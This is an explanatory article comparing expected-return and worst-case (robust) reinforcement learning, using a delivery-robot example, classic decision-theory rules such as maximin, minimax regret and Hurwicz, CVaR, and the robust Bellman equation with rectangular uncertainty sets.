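# Choosing between expected-return and worst-case reinforcement learning

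## What do the two kinds of learner maximise, and what makes an environment predictable?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the learner, tries actions and collects numerical rewards. The designer decides what earns reward, and the learner works out which behaviour earns the most. Because chance plays a part in nearly every task, researchers have to define "the most", and they use two definitions. An expected-return learner does best on average in the environment it expects. A worst-case learner, called robust in much of the literature, does as well as it can in the least favourable environment it considers possible. The two can behave differently given the same data. Which one to prefer depends a good deal on how predictable the environment is, though "predictable" here has little to do with noise.

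### The Markov decision process

Both kinds of learner usually work on the same mathematical model, the Markov decision process. For example, a delivery robot might carry a parcel from a depot to a customer by either a short icy path or a long dry one. The states are the situations the robot can be in: at the depot, at one of three points along the dry path, at the customer's door, or on its side in the snow. The actions are its options in each state. At the depot it can take either path, and along the dry path it can only keep going.

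For each state and action, the transition probabilities give the chance of each possible next state. Every step on the dry path succeeds. On the ice, the robot arrives with probability 1 − p and falls with probability p. "Markov" means that these chances depend only on the present state and action, not on what happened earlier. Each transition also has a reward, which here is 10 points for a delivery, −10 for a fall and 0 otherwise. The trip ends when the robot makes a delivery or falls.

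A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each situation, and its return is the total reward it collects, usually with a discount on later rewards. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a factor γ between 0 and 1. Suppose γ is 0.9. The icy path takes one step, so the delivery counts for its full 10 points. The dry path takes four steps, and the same delivery counts for 10 × 0.9³, or 7.29. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, a set of lecture notes, writes the expected return as

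R(π, P) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

where π is the policy, P is the whole table of transition probabilities, r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and E is the average over chance. (One can also read 1 − γ as the probability, at every step, that the whole enterprise stops and pays nothing more.) For the icy path the formula gives 10(1 − p) − 10p, which is 10 − 20p. The ice is the better choice whenever p is below about 13.6%.

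### The two objectives

The difficulty is that nobody tells the robot what p is. Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, a survey that shares its main title with Grand-Clément's notes, point out that the standard model assumes exact knowledge of the transition probabilities. In reinforcement learning the learner has only estimates from data, and estimates carry statistical error. Suppose the robot has fallen 10 times in 100 trips over the ice. The single best estimate, or nominal model, puts p at 10%. A textbook 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 4% to 16%, and a cautious designer might treat every value in that range as possible. That range is the uncertainty set. The two objectives are then:

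- Expected-return learner: choose π to maximise R(π, P̂), where P̂ is the nominal model.
- Worst-case learner: choose π to maximise the minimum of R(π, P) over every P in the uncertainty set.

| | Expected return under the nominal model (p = 10%) | Lowest expected return in the set (p = 16%) |
|---|---|---|
| Icy path | 8.0 | 6.8 |
| Dry path | 7.29 | 7.29 |
| Choice | Ice | Dry path |

Grand-Clément wants the second objective because returns can depend on the transition probabilities in complicated ways, so a policy that does well under P̂ may do badly under a model quite close to it. He describes the minimum as the move of an adversary, often called "Nature", who picks the model after the learner has picked the policy.

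The worst-case learner still averages over chance. The 6.8 in the table is an expected return, which counts both the falls and the eight or nine safe deliveries in every ten trips. The learner guards against the worst *model*, not the worst *outcome*, which is a fall, at −10. A learner that guarded against the worst outcome would avoid the ice at any value of p above zero, whereas this one would cross if the uncertainty set ran only from 8% to 12%.

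An expected-return learner can also consider many models at once, assigning a probability to each, as a Bayesian learner does. If the robot considered every chance of a fall from 4% to 16% equally likely, its average chance of falling on the next trip would be 10%, and it would take the ice. A worst-case learner can consider the same range and choose differently because it does not weight the possibilities by probability.

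### Two meanings of "average"

"Average reward" is confusing in this field because it can mean an average over chance or an average over time. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses one point per time step. The direct route is only 10 steps long but crosses a crowd, and each crossing carries a 1% risk that a passer-by wrecks the robot. The safe route takes 20 steps. Averaged over chance, the direct route earns about 89 points a trip and the safe route earns 80. Over time, however, a robot that always takes the direct route will almost surely be destroyed, after which it earns nothing.

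The mistake in this example came from a short horizon, since the figure of 89 covers a single trip. The example therefore doesn't show that expected-return learners are reckless. When later trips are included, the safe route's expected total overtakes the direct route's at the 23rd trip. A discounting learner that knows about the 1% also prefers the safe route if its discount factor per trip is above roughly 0.92.

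In another of their examples, which is harder to explain away, a player repeatedly stakes everything on a fair coin. Heads increases the player's wealth by 50% and tails reduces it by 40%, so expected wealth grows by 5% a round. But one head and one tail, in either order, leave the player with 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of the starting sum, so a typical player's wealth shrinks while a tiny and shrinking minority becomes enormously rich. All ten players in the simulation finished near zero. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm trained on the same game learned to bet less recklessly but still finished with less than it started with.

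A worst-case learner with the same objective would also stake everything, because the coin is known to be fair and the uncertainty set therefore holds only one model. Both learners go wrong because they average over chance when gains and losses multiply.

In more ordinary problems, the two averages agree in the long run. Baumann and colleagues prove this for processes with finitely many states and unchanging probabilities, if the policy leads from every starting point into the same recurring group of states and the process does not lock into a fixed cycle. A learner can then maximise long-run average reward, the reward per time step over an unlimited run, instead of discounted return. Either kind of learner can do this, and Suilen and colleagues list recent work on worst-case learners with that objective. Choosing between discounted and long-run average reward determines how a learner weighs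 rewards over time, but not how it handles an uncertain P.

### Predictable environments

Roulette is very noisy but, for a learner's purposes, perfectly predictable, because the odds of every outcome are known and anyone can calculate a policy's expected return. When the odds are known, the uncertainty set contains only one model. The lowest expected return over the set is then the expected return under that model, so both learners maximise the same quantity. This holds however noisy the environment is. A path on which the robot falls exactly half the time is far noisier than one on which it falls between 4% and 16% of the time, but both learners avoid the first path and disagree about whether to take the second.

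The economist Frank Knight wrote in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921) that a businessman need not foresee how any single venture will turn out if he knows the probability of every outcome, because over many ventures the losses become a fixed cost. In the crowd example, a company with a fleet of robots can likewise budget for the 1%, and the direct route is worth taking if a replacement costs less than about 910 points. Such budgeting isn't possible for a lone robot. Knight made a similar exception for decisions that put a person's whole fortune, or life, at stake.

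Odds can also be fixed but unknown, in which case more data narrows the estimate. Ignorance of the odds is called epistemic uncertainty, and the randomness that remains once they are known is called aleatoric. *Games of Knightian Uncertainty as AGI testbeds* (2024) illustrates the difference with games. With enough play, a good player should have no uncertainty left about what its actions do, but the dice stay random. If the robot makes 1,000 trips and still falls on 10% of them, the interval narrows to about 8% to 12%. The guaranteed return on the ice rises to 7.6, above the 7.29 of the dry path, and the two learners agree again. Noise matters here only because it means the robot needs more trips to estimate the odds.

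A learner with memory can discover fixed odds as it acts and exploit them. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, the learner keeps returning to a fork where one branch always leads to a reward of 1 and the other to nothing, but it doesn't know which is which. With γ at 0.9, the best policy without memory tosses a coin at every visit and guarantees a return of about 2.4. A policy with memory tosses the coin once, sees whether it gets the reward, and takes the right branch from then on. This guarantees about 4.3, compared with 4.7 for a learner that knew which branch was right from the start. If the branches could swap between visits without warning, memory would not help, and the best possible guarantee would again be 2.4.

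In that last case, the environment's odds drift. Ice melts and refreezes, so a thousand trips from January give a narrow interval that is wrong for March. Drift makes an environment unpredictable only when nobody knows the law it follows. Knight insisted that imperfect knowledge of the future upsets plans and that change under known laws does no harm. If the chance of a fall depends on temperature in a known way, the designer can add temperature to the state, and the path has known odds again.

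Suilen and colleagues distinguish two readings of the uncertainty set. In the static reading, the odds stay the same at every visit to a state, and in the dynamic reading, they may change each time. They cite Iyengar's theorem that both readings give the same worst-case value if the uncertainty about each state and action is independent of the rest and both the learner and Nature respond only to the present state. Drift in the odds therefore doesn't lower the guaranteed return for a learner of that type while the odds stay inside the set, but the guarantee no longer holds if they leave it.

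The remaining kind of environment reacts to the learner. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, give the examples of human drivers who anticipate an autonomous car's driving style and users who adapt to a recommendation system. A thief who learns the robot's timetable is a more hostile case. The danger of a route then depends on how often the robot takes it, so there is no single p to estimate, and past data come from the thief's response to a policy the robot may since have dropped. The worst-case objective suits opponents fairly well because Nature moves second, so it values each policy as if an enemy had read it in advance. The guarantee holds if the set includes everything the thief can do. However, the objective gives no credit for friendly responses, such as drivers making room for a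 car they have come to trust.

Knightian uncertainty, where the decision maker has no grounds for assigning probabilities, arises most often from drift without a known law and opponents with unknown plans. Knight used "risk" for cases where the distribution of outcomes over a group of instances is known, by calculation or from statistics. He used "uncertainty" for cases where it is not known, generally because the situation is "in a high degree unique" and there is no group of similar instances to count. SUERF's *radical uncertainty* quotes a 1937 passage in which Keynes drew much the same line, counting the price of copper twenty years ahead as uncertain but not roulette.

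An ordinary Markov decision process cannot represent Knightian uncertainty, because it requires an exact probability for every transition. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) reports an argument by Lehman and colleagues that the formalism excludes such uncertainty by axiom. A set of models with no probabilities assigned to them can represent some of it, namely unknown probabilities among states that the designer has listed. It offers no protection against a state that nobody listed, such as a closed bridge on the dry path.

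Knight was less strict about probabilities than his reputation suggests. He thought that a person facing a single decision puts a rough number on his own opinion and treats it like any other probability. He concluded that whether the uncertainty is measurable makes no practical difference in an isolated case. Someone who accepts this has a reason to put weights on the models and use an expected-return learner, even where the grounds for the weights are poor.

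## Which rules for deciding under uncertainty favour which learner?

A designer who follows Knight and puts rough numbers on their opinions will build an expected-return learner. Many decision theorists have looked for rules that don't need such numbers, and most of the arguments for a worst-case learner come from their work. As before, R(π, P) is the expected return of policy π under model P. The rewards measure utility, the economists' term for how much the designer values each outcome.

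### Averaging over the models

An expected-utility maximiser gives every model a weight w(P), with weights that add up to one, and looks for the highest weighted average:

choose π to maximise Σ w(P) R(π, P)

The classic defence of this rule comes from Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954. He derives the probabilities from seven postulates about preferences. Under one of them, the sure-thing principle, a person who would prefer one act to another if some event happened, and also if it didn't, should prefer that act without knowing whether the event happened. Anyone who satisfies all seven postulates chooses as if averaging utility under their own probability distribution.

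In a preface written in 1971, Savage added an argument from admissibility. A policy is admissible if no other policy does at least as well under every model and better under at least one. He thought that careful study of admissible policies leads "almost inexorably" to personal probabilities. Under fairly general conditions, every admissible policy is the best one for some weighting of the models, or a limit of such policies. On this view, a worst-case learner also has weights, but very pessimistic ones. For example, a worst-case delivery robot takes the dry path because the chance of a fall on the ice might be 16%, and an expected-return robot that was certain of 16% would do the same.

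These pessimistic weights change with the bet, however, which ordinary probabilities should not do. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, start from a thought experiment that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. Urn A holds 50 black balls and 50 red ones. Urn B also holds 100 black and red balls, but in unknown proportion. Correctly guessing the colour of a ball drawn from either urn wins $100. People tend not to care which colour they bet on, but they prefer betting on urn A to betting on urn B. No single probability distribution fits these choices. Preferring urn A for either colour implies that black and red each have a chance below one half in urn B, but the two chances must add up to one.

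### Taking the minimum over a set

Gilboa and Schmeidler's explanation is that people know too little about urn B to settle on one distribution, so they consider a set of distributions, C, and value each bet by its lowest expected utility over the set. For a learner, the rule is:

choose π to maximise the minimum, over w in C, of Σ w(P) R(π, P)

If C includes every mixture from all red to all black, a bet on urn B is worth $0 in the worst case, while a bet on urn A is worth $50. If C includes only mixtures with 40 to 60 black balls, a bet on urn B is worth $40 in the worst case.

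Their theorem states that a person's preferences have this form exactly when they satisfy five axioms. Three are standard, and the other two concern hedging. Someone who is indifferent between betting on black and on red from urn B can toss a fair coin to pick the colour, which gives a 50% chance of winning whatever the urn contains. The uncertainty-aversion axiom allows people to prefer this mixture to either bet, whereas Savage's theory treats a mixture of two equally good bets as no better than the bets themselves. The coin toss at the fork in Grand-Clément's example raised the guaranteed return for the same reason. The remaining axiom, certainty-independence, requires only that a preference between two bets stay the same when both are mixed with the same constant prize, which provides no hedge.

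The statistician Abraham Wald had already proposed taking the worst case over models. In the decision problem set out by Wald (1950), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, an experimenter knows a class of distributions that contains the true one, but not which member it is. The risk of a procedure is its expected loss from wrong final decisions plus the expected cost of the experiments. Wald's minimax rule chooses the procedure whose largest risk is smallest. With rewards in place of losses, it becomes maximin:

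choose π to maximise the minimum, over P, of R(π, P)

The worst-case learner's objective is Wald's minimax rule. In a passage that Gilboa and Schmeidler quote, Wald makes the modest claim that a minimax solution is, in general, reasonable when an a priori distribution "does not exist or is unknown to the experimenter".

Gilboa and Schmeidler observe that their axioms imply Wald's rule if one reads C as the set of possible distributions in a statistical problem. That gives the worst-case learner an axiomatic foundation like Savage's. But the theorem does not determine how large C should be, and C may contain a single distribution, so an expected-return learner satisfies the axioms too. The choice between the learners therefore depends on how much the designer is willing to rule out.

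*Objective and Subjective Rationality* defines two standards of choice using the same set of distributions. Choosing one act over another is objectively rational if the chosen act's expected utility is at least as high as the other's under every distribution in the set. It is subjectively rational if the chosen act's lowest expected utility across the set is at least as high as the other's lowest. When the chance of a fall was between 8% and 12%, crossing the ice was objectively rational because it had higher expected utility than the dry path under every model. When the range was 4% to 16%, neither path was objectively rational to choose over the other, so the worst-case learner's preference for the dry path was only subjectively rational.

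### Less pessimistic rules

Maximin looks only at the worst case. The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed in 1951 that the best case should count as well, with a fixed weight α on the worst case and 1 − α on the best:

choose π to maximise α × (lowest R(π, P)) + (1 − α) × (highest R(π, P))

Hurwicz's criterion scores each option by α times its worst result plus 1 − α times its best, so it is maximin when α is 1 and pure optimism when α is 0. Arrow and Hurwicz (2011), in *An optimality criterion for decision-making under ignorance*, a paper from the 1970s that the publisher later put online, justify using only these two results by trying to characterise complete ignorance. Someone who is completely ignorant about the states of the world has no reason to care how finely a description divides them. Splitting one middling state into ten should therefore change nothing, which rules out any form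 of averaging over states and leaves only the best and worst results. The argument doesn't fix α or even require it to be constant, and *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) points out that the weights could vary with the best and worst values.

Savage's minimax regret answers a different complaint about maximin. Suppose that policy A earns 0 under a bad model and 100 under a good one, while policy B earns 1 and 2. Maximin chooses B, which gains one point if the bad model is true and gives up 98 if the good one is. Minimax regret compares each policy with the best that anyone could have done under the same model:

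choose π to minimise the maximum, over P, of R*(P) − R(π, P)

where R*(P) is the return of the best policy for P. The largest regret is 1 for policy A and 98 for policy B, so this rule chooses A. A model under which every policy does badly has little influence on the choice.

Wald's rule can become minimax regret, depending on how one measures the loss. In his example of accepting or rejecting a lot of goods, the loss is a regret because it is zero for the right decision and, for a wrong one, grows with the distance between the share of defective items and a threshold. The rule is equivalent to maximin only when the loss is the negative of the return, which is how Gilboa and Schmeidler read it.

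By 1971, Savage had lost faith in minimax rules and listed them among the "ill-founded" devices of frequentist statisticians, who treat probability as long-run frequency. He had hoped to justify such devices by personal probability, but reported that he had failed with one after another.

### Two arms with uncertain odds

An experiment by Aryal and colleagues allows a direct comparison of the rules. It uses a bandit, a problem in which the learner repeatedly pulls one of several arms and receives a reward of 1 or 0. The probability of a reward of 1 is between 0.3 and 0.7 for arm 1 and between 0.4 and 0.8 for arm 2. An unknown and possibly adversarial mechanism chooses both probabilities again at every step, so past results don't help predict the next one.

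Aryal and colleagues' worst-case learner always pulls arm 2, which guarantees an average of 0.4 per pull, compared with 0.3 for arm 1. It keeps pulling arm 2 even if arm 1 has been giving rewards more often. They defend this by arguing that the mechanism could be making arm 1 look attractive to lower its reward once the learner switches.

Nearly all the rules choose arm 2, so the experiment does not favour maximin over the others. Under a uniform prior, which treats every value in each interval as equally likely, the expected return is 0.5 for arm 1 and 0.6 for arm 2. Minimax regret also chooses arm 2, whose largest regret is 0.3 (when the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.4), compared with 0.5 for arm 1 (when they are 0.3 and 0.8). Hurwicz's rule chooses arm 2 at every α, since both ends of its interval are higher. The worst-case learner had the lower worst-case regret only because its Bayesian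 rivals had put all their weight on single corners of the permitted region, including a corner where arm 1 is better. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a uniform prior would have matched their learner's choice.

The rules separate if arm 1 pays with a probability between 0.3 and 0.9 and arm 2 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6.

| Rule | Arm 1 [0.3, 0.9] | Arm 2 [0.4, 0.6] | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
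| Expected utility, uniform weights | 0.6 | 0.5 | Arm 1 |
| Maximin | 0.3 | 0.4 | Arm 2 |
| Minimax regret (lower is better) | 0.3 | 0.5 | Arm 1 |
| Hurwicz | 0.9 − 0.6α | 0.6 − 0.2α | Arm 2 if α is above 0.75 |
| Maxmin expected utility | 0.6 − 0.3ε | 0.5 − 0.1ε | Arm 2 if ε is above 0.5 |

The last row requires a choice of C. Suppose the designer trusts the uniform weights except for a fraction ε. Then C contains every mixture that puts weight 1 − ε on the uniform distribution and weight ε on any distribution. The learner is an expected-return learner at ε = 0 and a worst-case learner at ε = 1, and it switches to arm 2 at ε = 1/2.

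Minimax regret now favours the expected-return learner. If Aryal and colleagues had used these intervals, their learner would still have had the better guaranteed reward, but its worst-case regret would have been 0.5 per pull, compared with 0.3 for a learner that always pulled arm 1. A designer who worries about "the worst case" therefore has to decide whether that means the lowest reward or the largest regret.

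Both rules that choose arm 1 are open to question. The result of averaging depends on which quantity the designer spreads the weights over. If the designer treats every value of 1/p, the average number of pulls per win, as equally likely, the expected payments become 0.494 and 0.487, and arm 1's advantage almost disappears. Maximin is unaffected by any such change because the ends of the intervals stay the same.

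Adding an arm can change which of the existing arms minimax regret selects, even when the rule rejects the new one. If a third arm could pay with any probability from 0 to 1, the largest regret rises to 0.7 for arm 1 and 0.6 for arm 2, and is 0.9 for the new arm. The rule therefore switches from arm 1 to arm 2. These figures assume that the learner must commit to one arm. With only the original two arms, a learner that chooses at random can limit its largest expected regret to about 0.19 by pulling arm 1 with probability 5/8, provided the mechanism cannot respond to the draw.

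### Remote possibilities

The main objection to maximin is that it lets a very unlikely outcome determine the choice. The economist Harsanyi (1975) raised it in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality* against the philosopher John Rawls, who had used maximin to derive principles of justice. In Harsanyi's example, a New Yorker has two job offers, a tedious and badly paid one in New York and an excellent one in Chicago that requires flying there. The worst result of staying is a poor job and the worst result of flying is death in a crash, so maximin requires the New Yorker to stay, however unlikely a crash is and however good the Chicago job is. Maximin would also rule out crossing a street or driving over a bridge, because either could be fatal.

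Harsanyi described maximin's underlying fault as a failure of continuity. As an unfavourable event becomes less likely, it should eventually become unimportant, but under maximin its influence doesn't shrink at all. He granted Rawls that maximin sometimes gives reasonable advice, but held that when its advice differs substantially from that of expected utility, maximin is always the unreasonable one.

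The Chicago example takes the minimum over *outcomes*, whereas Wald's rule and the worst-case learner take it over *models*. If the poor job is worth 1, the excellent job 10 and death −1,000,000, flying is better on average when the chance of a crash is below about 9 in a million. If the New Yorker's uncertainty set runs from zero to 1 in a million, the lowest expected value of flying is about 9, so a worst-case learner takes the Chicago job. A carefully limited set excludes the implausible models in which a crash is likely, but the calculation still includes a crash at a realistic probability.

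This reply works against the example but does not fully answer the objection. Suppose the best estimate is still 1 in a million but the upper limit of the set is 1 in 50,000. Flying now has a guaranteed value of about −10, and the worst-case learner stays in New York. It would do so however strongly the evidence favoured the lower figure, because a model at the edge of the set counts as much as the best estimate, while a model just outside does not count at all. Harsanyi's objection about continuity therefore applies at the edge of the set. How much this matters depends on how the designer draws the edge, which can be done with several statistical methods. Making the set too large can hurt performance. In a second bandit experiment by Aryal and colleagues, the worst-case learner did much worse than the other learners when the trap it guarded against was rare.

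Harsanyi's claim that expected utility always gives the better advice is also harder to test outside examples like his. Air accidents have long statistical records, so everyone can agree that the probability of an accident is low and that a rule which ignores this probability is foolish. In the bandit with a hostile mechanism, there is no agreed probability that would show the choice of arm 2 to be unreasonable. Two followers of Savage could assign different probabilities and choose different arms.

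### Known odds and ruinous losses

A worst-case learner is poorly suited to risks like plane crashes, which are frightening because of the stakes rather than because the odds are unpredictable. Consider the robot choosing between a crowded direct route and a safe one. If the direct route earns 90 points on 99% of trips, and on the other 1% someone destroys the robot, which loses 500 points, the average is 84.1 points. The safe route always earns 80. Because these odds are known exactly, both learners take the direct route, even if losing 500 points would bankrupt the robot's owner.

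One remedy is to change the rewards. If bankruptcy makes losing a robot as bad as losing 2,000 points, the designer can set the reward for that loss to −2,000, and an expected-return learner will take the safe route. Gilboa and Schmeidler's formula likewise puts the stakes in the utilities and uses C only to represent ignorance of the probabilities.

Where the designer cannot settle on such a price, a risk measure may fit better. Conditional value at risk at level β, or CVaR, is the mean of the worst fraction β of outcomes. At a level of 5%, the worst outcomes on the direct route consist of the 1% of trips that destroy the robot and another 4% that earn 90 points:

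(1% × (−500) + 4% × 90) / 5% = −28

The safe route still scores 80, so a learner that maximises CVaR at this level takes it. At a level of 100%, CVaR is the ordinary average, and the learner takes the direct route. The learner switches from the safe route to the direct one at a level of about 59%.

CVaR is mathematically a worst case too, but over reweighted outcomes. Let an adversary change the probabilities of the outcomes, subject to the condition that no probability may grow by more than a factor of 1/β and that they still add up to one. Then

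CVaR of the return = the lowest average return the adversary can bring about

At a level of 5%, the adversary can multiply probabilities by up to 20. It does the most damage by starting with the worst outcome, so it raises the chance of destruction from 1% to 20% and leaves 80% for success. The average is then 0.2 × (−500) + 0.8 × 90, which is again −28. In general, the adversary multiplies the probabilities of the worst outcomes by 1/β until the new probabilities sum to 1, at which point it has covered exactly the worst fraction β of the original distribution. At a level of 1% or below, the factor is at least 100, so the adversary can make destruction certain, and the learner behaves like Harsanyi's New Yorker.

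In a task with many steps, the limit applies to the whole sequence of events. An adversary that has multiplied the chance of an unlucky first step by 10 can multiply the chance of an unlucky second step by only 2. An ordinary worst-case learner often assumes a stronger adversary, which can choose the worst permitted odds at every step regardless of what it did before.

A learner can guard against both unknown odds and ruinous outcomes, but the two kinds of caution compound. If the chance of destruction lies somewhere between 0.5% and 2%, it is 2% in the worst model, and the factor of 20 raises that to 40%. The direct route then scores −146. More trips would narrow the range but would not change the factor of 20, because it reflects how much loss the owner can bear.

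## How does a worst-case learner find its policy?

The delivery robot had only two routes, so its best policy was easy to work out by hand. A task with 20 states and four actions in each has more than a trillion policies, even counting only those that always take the same action in a given state, and the uncertainty set usually contains infinitely many models. No learner can evaluate every combination of policy and model, so both kinds of learner break the task into single steps. But a worst-case learner can do this correctly only if its uncertainty set has a certain structure.

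### The ordinary Bellman equation

The value of a state, v(s), is the highest expected return a learner can collect from that state onwards. If the learner already knew the value of every state it might reach next, it would only have to look one step ahead. For each action, it would average the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, and it would then take the action with the highest average. The Bellman equation requires the values to agree with that choice:

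v(s) = max over a of Σ P(s, a, s′) [ r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′) ]

Here P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, r(s, a, s′) is the reward for that transition, and the sum runs over all next states.

The unknown values appear on both sides of the equation, so the learner solves it by repeated substitution, called value iteration. It starts with a guess, such as zero for every state, substitutes it into the right-hand side to get better values, and repeats the step with those. In the delivery example, with a 10% chance of a fall, the first sweep gives a value of 10 to the last point on the dry path, where a delivery is one step away, and a value of 8 to the depot, which comes from the ice. The second sweep gives 9 to the middle point of the dry path, and the third gives 8.1 to the first point. The fourth sweep is the first in which the depot's calculation includes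 the delivery at the end of the dry path, which is worth 7.29 from the depot. The ice is still better, so the values stop changing.

Value iteration always converges when γ is below 1. If two sets of values differ by at most one point in any state, their averages over the next states also differ by at most one point, and discounting reduces that difference to at most γ points. Grand-Clément shows that each sweep therefore multiplies the largest error by at most γ. If γ is 0.9, 22 sweeps reduce the error to less than a tenth of its original size. With the same γ, the learner can stop when no value changes by more than 0.01 in a sweep, because every value is then within 0.1 of the correct one.

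### Adding the worst case

A worst-case learner doesn't have a single P to put into the equation. For each state and action it has a set U(s, a) of possible distributions over the next state, and it uses the one with the lowest average:

v(s) = max over a of [ min over p in U(s, a) of Σ p(s′) ( r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′) ) ]

This is the robust Bellman equation, and the learner can solve it with the same kind of sweeps. If the chance of a fall is between 4% and 16%, the ice is worth 6.8 in the worst case. The depot's value is 6.8 for the first three sweeps and rises to 7.29 on the fourth, when the robot switches to the dry path. The error still shrinks by a factor of γ with each sweep, because when two averages differ by at most one point under every p, their minimums over p also differ by at most one point.

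Suilen and colleagues describe the equation as a game in which two players take turns. The learner picks an action, then Nature sees it and picks a distribution from the set for that state and action. The next state is then drawn from that distribution.

In the robust Bellman equation, Nature responds to each action separately, whereas in the original objective it responds to the learner's whole policy with a single model. These two games have the same value only if Nature's separate responses always combine into a model in the uncertainty set.

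### One step with intervals

Finding the minimum in the equation is a small optimisation problem that the learner has to solve for every state and action in every sweep. This is easy for an interval learner, whose set is defined by a lower and an upper bound on each probability. Suppose an action can lead to three next states worth 10, 4 and 0, with the immediate reward and the discount already included.

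| Worth of next state | Nominal probability | Interval | Lower bound | Added | Worst-case probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.7 | 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.05 to 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.3 |

The calculation starts by giving every next state its lower bound. These add up to 0.65, so Nature still has 0.35 to hand out. It gives as much as possible to the worst state, which can take another 0.25 before reaching its upper bound of 0.3. The remaining 0.1 goes to the next worst state, and the best state stays at its lower bound. The action is then worth

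0.5 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 + 0.3 × 0 = 5.8

compared with 7.8 under the nominal probabilities. If the learner also has a safe action worth 6.5, the worst-case learner takes the safe action and the expected-return learner rejects it. They would disagree in the same way about any safe action worth between 5.8 and 7.8.

Filling the worst states first gives the true minimum because moving probability from a better state to a worse one always lowers the average, and when the procedure ends, no such move is possible without breaking a bound. The middle state receives whatever probability is left, which happens to equal its nominal probability of 0.2.

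The procedure depends on how the next states rank by value. This ranking can change from one sweep to the next, so the learner has to sort the states again each time. Suilen and colleagues point out that sorting them in the opposite order gives the best case instead of the worst. The best state then gets a probability of 0.8, the middle one 0.15 and the worst 0.05, for a value of 8.6.

### Rectangularity

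Nature's separate choices can be combined when the uncertainty set is rectangular, which means that Nature's choice in one place doesn't limit its choices elsewhere. The set is called rectangular because a rectangle contains every combination of a permitted width and a permitted height. Suilen and colleagues distinguish two versions. In a set that is rectangular by state and action, Nature picks the odds of the outcomes of each action in each state independently. In a set that is rectangular only by state, these odds can depend on each other for different actions in the same state.

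For example, suppose the robot can either walk or run across the ice, and nobody knows how slippery it is. If the designer gives walking and running separate ranges for the chance of a fall, the set is rectangular by state and action. If the designer knows that running always doubles the chance of a fall, one unknown number determines both risks, and the set is rectangular only by state. If the route has two icy stretches and the same unknown temperature determines the risk on both, the set is not rectangular.

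When the learner's policy is fixed, only Nature has a decision to make. Grand-Clément shows that with a rectangular set, Nature's problem is itself a Markov decision process. The states are the same, Nature's action in each state is to choose the odds, and its reward is the negative of the learner's. An ordinary Markov decision process can be broken into steps because a policy can combine any action in one state with any action in another. Rectangularity matters because it lets Nature combine its choices in the same way, so its problem can also be broken into steps.

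This also allows a second standard method, policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. For a worst-case learner, each evaluation means solving Nature's whole decision process, so a round takes more work than a sweep of value iteration. Linear programming, another common way to solve ordinary Markov decision processes, carries over less well. Suilen and colleagues note that the natural robust version is not convex, and convexity makes linear programs easy to solve.

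They also summarise results by Wiesemann and colleagues on what each structure implies. The results below apply to discounted return when Nature commits to one model and the set is convex, meaning it contains every mixture of any two of its members.

| Structure of the set | Kind of policy that is sufficient | Work needed to find a policy's worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Rectangular by state and action | One fixed action per state | Polynomial |
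| Rectangular by state only | Fixed action probabilities per state | Polynomial |
| Not rectangular | May need memory and randomness | NP-hard |

"Polynomial" means that the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. "NP-hard" means that the problem is at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody has found a fast general method.

Randomness helps in the second row because Nature must choose the odds for all the actions in a state without seeing which one the learner takes. In an example from Suilen and colleagues, a single number between 0.1 and 0.9 controls the odds for two actions, and raising it makes one action better and the other worse. Nature can hold a learner that always takes the same action to 55 points. A learner that tosses a fair coin between the two guarantees itself 75, because Nature can only lower one action's score by raising the other's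 by the same amount. In the robust Bellman equation for this setting, the learner chooses a probability for each action, and Nature chooses the odds for all the actions jointly.

The best probabilities can be irrational. Grand-Clément gives an example with two states, two actions and only simple numbers in its description, in which the learner should take one action with probability √3 − 1, or about 73%. This does little harm in practice, since value iteration only approximates the best policy.

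Grand-Clément proves that if either kind of rectangular set is closed and convex, the learner can guarantee the same return whether Nature picks the model before or after seeing the policy. The set therefore contains a least favourable model, for which the worst-case learner's policy is also the best expected-return policy. When the set is rectangular by state and action, a designer who knew this model could give it to an expected-return learner and obtain a worst-case policy. But finding the model generally requires solving the robust problem, because the worst odds depend on the values of the states.

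This shortcut can fail when the set is rectangular only by state. In the coin-toss example, the least favourable model sets the unknown number to 0.5, which makes both actions worth 75. An expected-return learner with that model gains nothing by tossing a coin. It might always take the first action, which guarantees only 55.

### Why the general problem is hard

Without rectangularity, even finding the worst case for a single known policy can be hard. Grand-Clément proves this using the classic puzzle of deciding whether a map of towns and one-way roads has a round trip that visits every town exactly once. No known method solves this puzzle quickly for every large map.

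Suppose there are ten towns, and a traveller with no decisions to make earns one point for each step spent in the home town. Nature sets the probability of each road out of each town to keep the traveller away from home for as long as possible, subject to one condition that links the towns: the probabilities on the roads *into* each town must also add up to one. Under this condition, the average time between visits home cannot be more than ten steps. Nature can make every return take exactly ten steps only if there is a round trip through all ten towns.

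If γ is 0.9, the traveller's lowest possible return on a map with such a trip is 1/(1 − 0.9¹⁰), or about 1.54, and it is higher on every other map. So anyone who could quickly calculate the worst case for large maps could also quickly solve the puzzle. The difficulty comes from the condition on incoming roads. If Nature could choose separately for each town, the learner could find the worst case with ordinary value iteration.

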